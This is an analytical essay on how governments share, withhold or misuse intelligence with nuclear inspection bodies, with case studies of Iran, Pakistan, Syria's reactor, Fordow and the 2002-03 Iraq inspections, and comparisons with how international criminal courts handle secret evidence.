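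Iran has also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, a December 2026 blog post, repeats the accusation but gives no evidence for it.

### Access after the attacks

The attacks ended most of the inspections. On the day of the Board's vote, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the following morning. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. It had also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, fairly close to weapons grade.

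Iran and the agency agreed in September 2025 on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reported that Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution criticising Iran that November. A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the agency said that a provisional deal between the United States and Iran required access for its inspectors, but *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* (The Jerusalem Post) reported that Tehran would keep key sites closed until a final agreement.

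The Board had put off reporting Iran to the Security Council for more than a year. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Russia and China, which can veto sanctions, both voted against the referral, so it was probably symbolic. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributed the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate with the long investigation of the uranium traces. By then, the agency was at least as worried about the missing stockpile.

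At the start of December 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026) reported from the Board's November meeting that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation blamed the victim for the disruption. Ten days later, The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reported, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections of the sites while refusing to condemn the attacks on them.

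The agency acknowledged in its report of 13 November that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency's suggestion that Iran take "incremental steps" to let inspectors return, and its statement that it could not conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. That statement concerns what inspectors could check and does not mean they had found a diversion.

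### How courts deal with secret evidence

Criminal courts also depend on governments for secret information, and they have had to develop more exact rules because a defendant can go to prison. The best known are those of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

Under the tribunal's Rule 70, a government could give the prosecutor information in confidence, solely to help find other evidence. The prosecutor could not disclose the information or its origin without the government's consent, and even with consent had to disclose it to the accused before using it in court. A secret tip could therefore lead investigators to a mass grave, but the case had to rest on evidence the accused could see, such as what investigators found there.

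A government that did let its information into court kept some control over it. The judges could not order it to produce more, and its witness could refuse to answer questions on confidential matters. In December 2003 General Wesley Clark, who had commanded NATO's forces in the Kosovo war, testified against Slobodan Milošević. American officials sat in the courtroom, the judges limited the subjects of cross-examination, and the United States could request deletions before Clark's testimony became public. Milošević objected to these terms, but he heard the evidence and could challenge it. The judges kept the power to exclude evidence if such limits made the trial unfair.

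The International Criminal Court's statute has a similar provision. Article 54(3)(e) allows the prosecutor to promise secrecy for information that will serve solely to generate new evidence. But the prosecutor must also give the defence anything that may point to innocence. These obligations conflicted in the court's first trial, that of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting and using child soldiers. The prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents in confidence, most of them from the UN, that might have helped the defence. The suppliers would not let the prosecutor show them to Lubanga or, in many cases, to the judges.

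On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to open, the judges halted it, ruling that they could not guarantee a fair trial without knowing what was in the documents. They also criticised the prosecutor for using the secrecy provision to gather evidence in general, when the statute allowed it only for obtaining leads. The halt lasted until November. By then, the suppliers had agreed to let the judges read everything and decide what the defence needed to receive, sometimes as a summary. The trial opened in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

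No judge could have stopped the investigation of Iran in this way. The agency staff who questioned the supplier of the alleged studies documents and judged its answers were also running the investigation. The agency also has no published duty to tell an accused state about information in that state's favour. If one of the ten or more governments that supplied information for the 2011 annex had doubts about a document, Iran had no right to be told.

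The agency's looser practice has a reasonable defence. Unlike a criminal defendant, who may stay silent while the prosecution has to prove guilt, a state under safeguards has promised to declare all its nuclear material and let the agency check. When the agency asks about a document it can't hand over, it is asking for information the state already owes, and the Board can act merely because the agency is unable to verify compliance. If inspectors had to show every tip to the accused before asking about it, governments would supply far fewer tips, and a state hiding something would have time to move it. But a finding of non-compliance can lead to sanctions on a whole country, which is a strong reason to give the accused a real chance to reply.

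Rule 70's distinction between a lead and proof seems to be a good way to balance these concerns, and the agency has partly followed it. It was fair to use the alleged studies to decide what to ask Iran in 2008, but harder to justify using them to support a conclusion in 2011, while Iran still had no copies. The agency did better at Turquzabad and Varamin, where it used intelligence to decide where to inspect and then based most of its argument on the samples. The samples were persuasive without the suppliers having to reveal anything more.

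But this works only when the alleged activity would leave physical traces. Engineers can redesign a missile's nose on a computer without handling uranium, so no sample could have shown whether the Shahab-3 drawings were genuine. Either the accused has to see more of such evidence, or someone independent of both the supplier and the investigators has to examine it on the accused's behalf.

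## Why do governments withhold evidence or share it late?

The IAEA could question Iran about the alleged studies because a government had supplied the documents, but governments have kept other evidence from the agency for months or years. They can always say that they are protecting a source, and often they are, but they also withhold evidence to shield an ally, hide a planned attack or wait for a better moment to make an accusation. They may also fear that publicity would weaken the rule they want to enforce.

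The theory of disclosure dilemmas does not cover most of these motives. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that a government may prefer to use what it knows as leverage in private talks, or may not want the rule enforced at all, but they set these cases aside. They examined the fear of publicity separately.

### When exposing a violation encourages others

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson argued that publicising violations can also harm international rules, although most theories of international cooperation treat publicity as good for rules because it shames violators and reassures everyone else. Under what they call the threat mechanism, a state that learns its rival is building a bomb may want one for its own defence. Under the pessimism mechanism, even a distant state may conclude that violations are common and that it would face little blame for joining in.

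Their model involves three countries. The first decides whether to start a weapons programme, which would break a rule. The second, an enforcer, can see what the first has done, but the third cannot. If there is a violation, the enforcer learns how severely it can punish the violator, then chooses whether to expose the violation. An exposed violator can give up the programme and escape punishment, or continue and accept it. The third country then decides whether to break the rule as well.

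In the model, the enforcer wants as few violations as possible and is slightly worse off if it hides one. It cannot invent a violation, and the third state believes only evidence. Under these assumptions, the enforcer publishes its evidence unless it cannot make the violator stop and silence would keep the third state from following the violator's example.

The third state knows that the enforcer may be hiding violations, so silence only partly reassures it. Suppose, for illustration, that it gains 6 by keeping the rule if its neighbour is also keeping it, and loses 6 if the neighbour is secretly arming. It will then keep the rule as long as the chance that the neighbour is arming is below 50%. Out of 100 neighbours, 40 have no programme and 60 start one. The enforcer can stop 30 of the programmes, so it exposes those and hides the other 30. When the enforcer is silent, the chance that the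 neighbour is arming is 30 in 70, or about 43%, and the third state keeps the rule. If the enforcer could stop only 12 programmes and hid the other 48, the chance would be 48 in 88, or about 55%. The third state would then start its own programme without seeing any evidence, so hiding violations would no longer prevent it from arming.

Carnegie and Carson regard this as a long-term danger of concealment. The enforcer cannot credibly promise to reveal everything, because it will have good reason to break that promise whenever it finds a programme it cannot stop. They suggest an international body would find it harder to hide violations because many states take part in its work.

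### What the nuclear cases showed

Carnegie and Carson used declassified American documents to test the model on 13 secret programmes active after 1967, counting Iraq twice. The model predicts concealment only in the bottom right of the table.

| | United States thought it could stop the programme | United States thought it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya | Argentina, Brazil |
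| High risk that others would follow | North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

Carnegie and Carson conclude that the United States concealed those five programmes and publicised the other eight. Israel is the clearest case. By 1969 American officials had concluded that it had a bomb and would not give it up. They feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries as far away as Sweden and Japan would lose interest in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." That September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's nuclear status secret. Officials expected leaks but hoped that enough doubt would remain to delay other countries by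 five to ten years. The documents Carnegie and Carson quote are about how other states would react, not about sources.

American officials did not expect to stop Brazil's programme either, but they publicised it because they thought Argentina was unlikely to respond by building a bomb.

A perfect score over 13 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two researchers judged both what officials expected and whether they had concealed anything. They also define publicity broadly, counting South Korea as a publicised case because the United States quietly consulted possible suppliers and let officials leak the story to newspapers.

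The main rival explanation is that governments withhold evidence to shield allies. Carnegie and Carson reply that India and Iraq were not American allies. Neither had a formal alliance with the United States, but the United States helped Iraq in its war against Iran for much of the 1980s. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence for their side, since both depended on American protection and the United States exposed them anyway. They concede that Pakistan's case is "overdetermined", meaning the United States had more reasons to stay silent than it needed.

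### American silence about Pakistan

The same two researchers have cited Pakistan in 1978 as an example of both source protection and fear of publicity. The documents support both explanations and a third.

Pakistan was pursuing a bomb by two routes. It wanted to finish a French-designed plant for extracting plutonium, but France cancelled the project that summer under American pressure. It was also secretly buying parts for a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium, using designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had stolen in the Netherlands.

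The United States was silent in public, but telegrams in the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* show that in November 1978 it warned 12 supplier governments in confidence, telling them about the purchases and about "highly sensitive information" that Pakistan was working on the design of a nuclear explosive. It also had its diplomats in Vienna discreetly ask IAEA officials to watch Pakistan's declared reactors closely. Since Carnegie and Carson count private sharing with other governments as publicity, it isn't obvious that Pakistan belongs among their concealed cases.

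The reasons for going no further appear in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified papers. In late November the CIA worried that a diplomatic protest would help Pakistan learn how much American intelligence knew, and so compromise American sources. This concern was real and expressed in private, but it appears in a briefing paper about aid to Pakistan. The State Department was anxious to restore that aid because the Shah of Iran was losing his grip on power and communists had taken over Afghanistan. American law required aid to end if Pakistan was importing enrichment technology, so a public accusation would have been awkward. A week later an intelligence officer described an example of Carnegie and Carson's threat mechanism, warning that if India learned of the programme, its own interest in nuclear weapons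 might grow.

On 24 January 1979 the American ambassador apparently showed General Zia, Pakistan's military ruler, satellite photographs of the centrifuge plant at Kahuta. The United States then had little reason to keep hiding the photographs from Pakistan, though the CIA may still have been protecting other sources, such as whoever had revealed the purchases. In April the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over the enrichment programme, and Indian intelligence confirmed that Pakistan had centrifuge technology. According to Joshi (2022), the confirmation greatly surprised India's prime minister, Morarji Desai. American discretion may have helped keep him uncertain until then.

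The quiet approach had some success. The United States sent about 300 more messages to other governments over the next three years, and its arms control agency claimed that the tighter export controls had delayed enrichment by two years. But the agency had a stake in that conclusion, and Britain had noticed some of the purchases too late to stop them.

In the 1980s, protecting an ally became a much more important reason for withholding evidence. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, President Reagan did not want to endanger Pakistan's role in supplying the Afghan fighters. The United States stayed silent even after that war. In October 1994 Hibbs, then an editor at the trade journal *Nucleonics Week*, revealed the site of a reactor that Pakistan was building at Khushab. Sources in Washington then told him that American intelligence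 had known about the project for years. The IAEA had not known about the reactor, though it also had no right to inspect it.

### The reactor in the Syrian desert

Syria, unlike Pakistan, had promised to declare all its nuclear work. North Korea had helped it build a secret reactor in Syria's eastern desert that closely resembled the North Korean one at Yongbyon. Bowen and colleagues write that Israel reportedly found the reactor after it had missed Libya's centrifuge purchases and reviewed all its intelligence on the region. Israel told the United States, which decided against bombing the reactor. Neither government told the IAEA before Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Syria soon demolished what was left.

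Before the attack, the two governments had a military reason not to involve the agency. Once inspectors asked about the building, Syria could have strengthened its air defences or fuelled the reactor, which would have made bombing it far more dangerous. An open investigation would also have made the attack harder to justify.

This does not explain why the United States waited another seven months, until April 2008, to brief the agency and the public. American officials said they had kept quiet because publicity might have pushed Syria into retaliating against Israel. President Bush gave the same reason a few days later, and added that disclosure could now put pressure on North Korea and send a message to Iran. Officials had even released photographs taken inside the reactor building, which revealed to Syria much more about Israel's or America's access than an address would have.

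ElBaradei complained that the agency had received the information too late to establish the facts, and criticised Israel for bombing first. His inspectors reached the site in June 2008. *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor* (Schulte, 2010) reports that Syria had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. Syria also refused to let the inspectors see three other suspect sites, where satellite pictures later showed signs of a clean-up.

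The inspectors' samples nevertheless contained particles of processed uranium that Syria had not declared. Syria said they came from Israeli weapons. The agency thought this improbable, and the particles were not depleted uranium, the kind some munitions contain. It found more unexplained particles at a research reactor in Damascus that August. These discoveries gave it grounds to investigate that did not depend on American or Israeli evidence. Syria then called the sites military and stopped cooperating.

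Schulte, the American ambassador to the agency until 2009, blames the Syrian government for the stalemate. Syria certainly caused most of it, and might have kept inspectors away even if they had asked to visit the day after the bombing. But the United States and Israel had given up the best chance of a clear answer by not confronting Syria while the reactor was still standing. The agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On 9 June the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action.

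### Waiting at Fordow

The enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, was still intact when the evidence came out. American officials said in September 2009 that they had been watching the site for several years and had waited until they had very strong evidence of its purpose. This reason is believable, since tunnels in a mountain can have many uses and Iran could have offered an innocent explanation.

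Iran wrote to the agency first, in a short letter on 21 September. The United States, Britain and France gave the agency detailed evidence three days later, and their leaders went public the next day at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh.

The delay probably made the accusation stronger. Inspectors visited in October and found a plant with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. In November the Board called on Iran to stop building it. Schulte gives the vote as 25 to 3, with both Russia and China in the majority, which was unusual for a resolution on Iran. It is less clear whether the vote would have gone differently a year earlier. During the delay Iran had kept digging, and its letter allowed it to claim it had declared the plant voluntarily. Iran argued that it owed the agency only 180 days' notice before bringing in nuclear material, while the agency held that Iran should have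 reported the plant when it decided to build it.

The three governments could have told the agency in confidence, but its questions might have led Iran to start again at a site that nobody was watching. A government can therefore have good reason to protect its ability to watch a site, even when no informant is in danger. Holding back let the governments keep watching for a few years, but neither the delay nor the disclosure stopped the plant, which was enriching uranium by January 2012.

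### Telling a source concern from a pretext

The more an accused state already knew, the less convincing it is that a government withheld evidence to protect a source. Outsiders can sometimes find out what the state knew, even though they cannot see the source. Pakistan knew about the American satellite photographs of Kahuta by January 1979, so American silence about them after that was probably due more to concerns about aid and India than to protecting the satellite. Syria knew from the night of the bombing that Israel had found its reactor. The United States may still have been protecting whoever supplied the photographs of the interior, but it could have told the IAEA where the reactor had stood without mentioning those photographs.

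Whom the government told can also help show why it withheld evidence. If it is worried only about its sources, it should be willing to brief a few officials it trusts, or at least give them a location. The confidential warnings about Pakistan are equally consistent with real concern for sources and a wish to avoid embarrassing Zia. A refusal to tell even the inspection body is more suspicious, though the government may have reason to think the body leaks.

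The timing of a disclosure is hard to interpret because a government may have had more than one reason to wait. When it publishes at a moment that suits its diplomacy, as the United States did over Syria, its earlier silence can look like a matter of convenience. An informant may also have escaped in the meantime, which the government would be unlikely to announce.

Internal papers are the best evidence of why governments withhold intelligence or share it late, but they come out decades later and tend to show several motives at once. They are also incomplete where it matters most. When the State Department released its 1978 telegrams on Pakistan, it held some documents back for other agencies to review. The Wilson Center thought these might be CIA reports on Pakistan's purchasing agents abroad. Such reports could have shown what sources the CIA had to protect.

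## What happens when the shared intelligence is wrong?

Israel and the United States were right about the Syrian reactor, but inspectors lost the chance to confirm it because nobody told them in time. The United States and Britain were mostly wrong about Iraq in 2002. They believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme, and they gave inspectors part of the evidence. Inspectors worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 17 March 2003 and found serious errors in the intelligence, but the United States and its allies invaded anyway.

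### How the CIA chose what to share

UNMOVIC, now led by Hans Blix, and the IAEA's Iraq team could go anywhere in the country without notice. But inspectors had been away for four years and knew little about what Iraq had done in that time. Their absence had also hurt the CIA. Its director, George Tenet, said in a speech covered by PBS (2004) that the agency's estimates had drawn on years of UN inspections until the inspectors left, and afterwards mainly on informants and technical intelligence.

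The CIA's list of suspect sites had about 550 entries. The agency thought inspectors were more likely to find something at about 150 of these, and ranked those 150 as high, medium or low priority, partly by how recently it had noticed suspicious activity there. It then set aside many sites that the inspectors already knew about and on which it had no new information. By the time inspections ended, it had prepared 67 briefing packages on the most promising of the remaining sites. It also answered requests from the inspectors.

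Sharing only a short list was reasonable, since about 100 inspectors could not search 550 sites quickly and would have gained little from a lot of old data. A short list also exposes fewer sources. But it meant the CIA decided which of its own suspicions the inspectors would test first.

UNMOVIC received tips through a small office for outside information, under stricter rules than those of UNSCOM, whose ties to intelligence agencies had become a scandal. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that suppliers had to know that very few people would see their information. The tips came slowly at first. In January, Dawn reported that Colin Powell, the American Secretary of State, said his government had begun giving inspectors "significant intelligence" only in the last few days, after they had already visited about 125 sites. By early March about a dozen countries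 had supplied information, according to the United Nations (2003). The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) noted an increase towards the end, but still described the information as limited.

### What the number 21 counts

In February 2003 Senator Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, pressed Tenet at two public hearings on how many sites the CIA had shared with inspectors. Tenet answered that the CIA had briefed them on all the high and moderate value sites. *CIA 'sabotaged inspections and hid weapons details'* (Buncombe, 2003) reported that Tenet conceded that week that inspectors might not have known about "a handful". On 6 March Tenet wrote that the CIA had now given the inspectors "detailed information" on all the high and moderate value sites. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, gave Levin a similar assurance the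 same day.

The CIA released the actual figures in January 2004, in a letter that Levin (2004), in *Flawed Intelligence Assessments*, put into the Senate record.

| Priority | Sites on the list | Sites with any information shared | Sites with a briefing package |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37 | 33 | 21 |
| Medium | 68 | 51 | 30 |
| Total | 105 | 84 | 51 |

Levin's figure of 21, the difference between 105 and 84, is the number of sites on which the CIA shared nothing. Four of them were high priority. But Tenet's letter had said the information was detailed, and if only a briefing package counts as detailed, he was wrong about 54 sites. The assurances were false by either measure, and in July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee also concluded that officials' public statements on this point had been incorrect.

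The CIA said that it had chosen the sites where inspectors were most likely to find something, and that the inspectors already had data on many of the others. This may account for most of the missing packages, but it is less convincing for the 21. According to VOA, a CIA spokesman could not say why the agency had not shared those. The letter did not mention source protection.

Levin argued that a truthful answer would have been an obstacle to war, because it would have strengthened the case for letting inspectors finish. He had voted against the war, and he admitted he could only speculate about Tenet's motive. He had also accused the CIA of undermining the inspections, a charge that is harder to establish. None of the 21 sites could have held the stockpiles the CIA expected, because Iraq had none. But if inspectors had searched those sites and found nothing, that would have been useful to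 know before the war.

### What inspectors found where they were sent

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* lists 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites and 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) reported that UNMOVIC had found no evidence of continuing weapons programmes and no significant quantities of banned items, apart from Al Samoud 2 missiles. Iraq itself had declared these missiles, and UNMOVIC had destroyed 50 of them by the time inspections ended.

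Most of these visits did not start from a tip. Blix later said governments had suggested about 100 sites and his inspectors had time for about 30. He told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that only three of the intelligence-led visits turned up anything, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. On one, to a private home, inspectors found documents mostly about using lasers to enrich uranium. Another apparently led to missile engines that Iraq had imported illegally. Blix sometimes counted a dozen empty chemical warheads as the third find, but at other times he said his inspectors had found them without a tip, at a site Iraq had declared.

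Britain's tips covered 19 sites, according to its official Iraq Inquiry. UNMOVIC visited seven of them, examined part of another and surveyed one more with ground-penetrating radar. British officials later claimed four successes in ten, which is fair only if finding old documents counts as a success.

Blix thought both governments should have learned from the failures that their sources were poor. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a government is 90% sure that Iraq has hidden weapons (odds of 9 to 1), and that each tip has a one in ten chance of leading to weapons if they exist. If they do exist, thirty tips would all fail only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If they don't, all thirty are certain to fail. Thirty failures therefore cut the odds to about 0.38 to 1, a probability of 28%.

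If each tip had only a one in twenty chance of leading inspectors to weapons that existed, the government would still be 66% sure Iraq had them after 30 failures. The failures also count for less if Iraq was moving weapons around, or if many of the tips came from the same informants. But a government that blames the failures on poor tips is admitting that some of its reasons for believing in the weapons were poor too.

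On 20 February Blix told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, about the three sites. He said he still tended to think Iraq had hidden weapons, but perhaps not many. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear. The Iraq Inquiry records that three days earlier Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had advised that inspections were not guaranteed to produce conclusive physical evidence. He was right that inspectors can miss things, but if the government was not prepared to change its mind when they found nothing, inspections could only confirm what it already believed.

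### The letters from Niger

The IAEA had more success checking documents. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of letters in which officials in Niger appeared to agree to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium a year. In December the agency asked the United States for its information on Iraqi attempts to buy uranium. On 28 January 2003 President Bush told Congress, citing the British government, that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. The United States gave the agency the letters about a week later.

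The United States told the inspectors about its doubts, but it had not warned the president's audience. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a secret memorandum of 11 March, quotes the warning to the inspectors that the United States "could not confirm these reports" and had questions about some of the claims.

The agency questioned both governments and compared the format, contents and signatures of the letters with those of genuine correspondence from Niger. CNN (2003) reported that the president's signature looked "childlike", and that a letter dated October 2000 was on the paper of a military government from the 1980s. The foreign minister who had supposedly signed that letter had left office 14 years earlier. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Four days later the CIA said in its memorandum that it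 did not dispute this.

Blix, who had no part in this work, later recalled that the agency had needed less than a day to spot the forgery. If the agency had received the letters in October, it could have finished the whole investigation before the president's speech, even if that took a month. The check was quick because the agency had copies of the letters to study, while Iran's experts never had copies of the alleged studies documents. Niger's government also cooperated and could supply genuine letters for comparison.

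The agency rejected the letters' account of a uranium sale, but said this did not prove that Iraq had never sought uranium. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence to support its claim, but the agency could not test that intelligence because it did not have it.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy large numbers of strong aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across. The CIA believed they were for gas centrifuges. Centrifuge experts at the American Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, as Iraq claimed. Powell told the Security Council about this disagreement, but argued that Iraq had specified the tubes too precisely for ordinary rockets and had kept tightening the specification.

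The IAEA assembled a team of people who had manufactured centrifuges. It visited the factories, interviewed staff, and collected rocket designs, purchase records and committee minutes. According to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets they were trying to copy. The copies performed badly. Several committees then took up the project, and each changed the specifications.

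So the feature that Powell found suspicious had an ordinary explanation, which the CIA could not have learned by examining the tubes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which had investigated inside the factories with Iraq's cooperation, concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. The American team that searched Iraq after the war found nothing to contradict this conclusion.

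### Powell's presentation

On 5 February, with Tenet seated behind him, Powell (2003) publicly set out the American case in *Remarks to the United Nations Security Council*, using slides and recordings. ReliefWeb's *Powell presents US case to Security Council of Iraq's failure to disarm* quotes his assurance that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources." Stevenson had made a similar presentation in 1962, but his photographs showed the Cuban missile sites themselves, while Powell's showed trucks and bunkers that supported his case only if his analysts had interpreted them correctly.

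He also played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. In one, from the day before inspections resumed, they worried about what to say if inspectors noticed a "modified vehicle". In another, an officer told his subordinate to look for "forbidden ammo". In a third, a colonel ordered a captain to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions. Playing the recordings revealed to Iraq which conversations the United States could hear, a few weeks before the United States expected to fight its army. The government evidently put a high value on persuading its audience.

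| Claim | Evidence Powell offered | What checking found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq removed chemical weapons from a depot before inspectors came | Satellite images of bunkers and a supposed decontamination truck | Iraq had no stockpile to move |
| Officers were hiding banned weapons | Intercepts | They were probably making sure that none were left |
| Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons | Drawings and four human sources | The factories did not exist |
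| The tubes were for centrifuges | Their precise dimensions | They were for rockets |
| The Al Samoud 2 flew too far | Test data and inspectors' findings | Correct |

The claim about the missile held up best, and it owed the most to inspectors and to what Iraq itself had declared.

The intercepts are the most troubling failure, because the recordings seem to have been genuine. An American military study of captured Iraqi records, published in 2006, found that Saddam Hussein had decided to comply and that his officers were searching for leftovers that might embarrass him. Analysts who remembered a decade of deception took orders to clean up as orders to hide evidence. Powell also made the order about ammunition sound worse than it was. In the State Department's translation, the officer was told to "inspect" some scrap and abandoned areas, but Powell said he was told to "clean out" all of them.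 Revealing raw evidence helps an audience judge whether it is authentic, but not whether the government has interpreted it correctly.

Before Powell's speech, the State Department's own intelligence bureau objected to 38 claims in a draft, and his team removed 28. Powell left out the claim about uranium from Niger altogether. The claim about the decontamination truck stayed, although the bureau had warned that it could be an ordinary water truck. Nine days after the speech, Blix told the Council that the depot was a site Iraq would have expected him to inspect. The two images were also taken several weeks apart, so the movement between them could have been routine.

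American newspapers received the speech well. Ten eastern European governments that were joining NATO or hoped to called the evidence compelling that day, but they had good reasons to support the United States regardless of what the slides showed. Positions on the Council hardly changed. Several members asked for more time for inspections, according to the United Nations' *US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence of Iraq's Failure to Disarm* (2003), and France proposed strengthening them. The United States and Britain abandoned a second resolution in March when it became clear that the Council would not pass it, as the National Security Archive recounts. Powell mainly persuaded people who already trusted his government, as the American envoys had in 1962.

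### The informant called Curveball

The claim about mobile factories came mainly from Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that he had worked on trucks fitted out to produce biological weapons. The Germans sent the United States about 100 reports of his statements under the code name Curveball, but would not let the CIA question him. When CIA officers met him in 2004, he could not explain the contradictions in his story, and the agency withdrew his reports. In 2011 he admitted that he had lied.

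Powell told the Council that four sources supported the claim about mobile factories. But a presidential commission found in 2005 that almost all the intelligence on them came from Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled another of the four a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody connected the warning with his report, so the report stayed in circulation.

Source protection helped hide all this. The Council heard only that there was an eyewitness. American analysts read summaries of Curveball's account without knowing his name, and could not judge him for themselves. The day before Powell gave the speech, one American official who had met Curveball read a draft and questioned his reliability. A CIA officer answered that the war would happen regardless of what Curveball had said. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, said he had passed on a German warning that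 Curveball might be inventing things. Tenet and his deputy denied receiving it, and Powell said nobody had told him of any doubts.

German intelligence had ordinary reasons for its secrecy. An informant may have relatives at home, and a service that hands its sources to others will soon have fewer informants. But secrecy that protects informants from the accused state also denies allies the chance to notice that one is lying. An outside body could reduce this danger without learning the informant's name if the supplier told it how many sources the reports came from and whether anyone had questioned those sources directly.

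The inspectors could test the story without any of that, because they had a location. A few days after the speech, UNMOVIC searched the plant near Baghdad where Curveball said the trucks had used doors at the end of a building. The inspectors found a wall blocking the trucks' supposed route, and their samples showed no trace of biological weapons. American satellites had already photographed the wall, but analysts had dismissed it as an Iraqi trick. On 7 March, Blix reported that inspectors had found no evidence of mobile production units.

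Blix thought the case for hidden anthrax was strong, but part of it depended on a CIA document that the agency would not show him, so he would not tell the Council that the anthrax still existed. In January he said only that there were strong indications Iraq had kept some, and that it might still exist.

### Time to use the results

By 7 March the inspectors had answered two of the main nuclear allegations and found no evidence of the reported mobile factories. Blix told the Council that he needed months, not weeks or years, to settle the remaining questions. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but later reported that it had not had time to complete its assessment.

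The case against waiting had some merit. Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme until UNSCOM uncovered it in 1995, so American officials had grounds to doubt that inspectors would find everything. Blix agreed that the threat of force had made Iraq cooperate, and the United States could not keep a large army in the desert indefinitely. Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, argued that inspections with no end date would not disarm Iraq unless it cooperated fully at once. Inspectors could also never prove that a country the size of Iraq had no weapons.

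But the inspectors could test particular claims, and were doing so quickly. According to remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2004), they could have visited every suspected site with more time, and launching the war would have become harder once they had found nothing. That was much less certain in March 2003 than it looked a year later. Governments might still have decided that the weapons were somewhere else.

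A government could limit this temptation by saying beforehand which results would change its mind. It could, for example, name the 30 sites it suspects most, give inspectors all the intelligence it can share on them, and agree to review its sources if all 30 are clean. Such a promise would be hard to enforce, but breaking it in public would be embarrassing. Inspectors also have to report failed tips as plainly as successful ones and ask early for copies of any documents that a government plans to use in public.

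UNMOVIC had 84 inspectors in Iraq at the end of February 2003. After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,500 people, to search the country. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

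## Can an inspection body be used for spying?

The CIA gave UNMOVIC dozens of briefing packages on Iraq, and under UNMOVIC's rules it was supposed to receive nothing in return. Those rules were a response to the experience of UNSCOM, which worked in Iraq from 1991 to 1998. UNSCOM relied on American aircraft, borrowed staff and foreign analysts, and it helped American, British and Israeli intelligence agencies eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces. In January 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had kept some of the results for its own use. Two months later the Washington Post reported that the United States had also been spying without UNSCOM's knowledge.

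### Why sharing turns into an exchange

A government that sends inspectors to a building will want to know what they found there, if only to learn whether its informant was telling the truth. Suppose that a fifth of its informants are good. Their tips lead inspectors to something half the time, while the other informants' tips do so 5% of the time. A tip from an untested informant then has a 14% chance of success. If the inspectors report that it worked, the chance that the informant is good rises from 20% to 71%, and that informant's next tip has a 37% chance of success. If they report that it failed, the chance that the informant is good falls to 12%. If they report nothing, the government has no way to choose between its informants, and the inspectors go on receiving poor tips.

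Inspectors also have to tell governments what information they need. A government with thousands of reports on a country cannot pick out the useful ones unless it knows which questions are still open, but those questions reveal where the inspectors may go next.

Inspectors see more than what they came to inspect. Someone who enters a military base to look for missile parts also learns who guards it and how the buildings are laid out. A government that may one day bomb the base would want this information.

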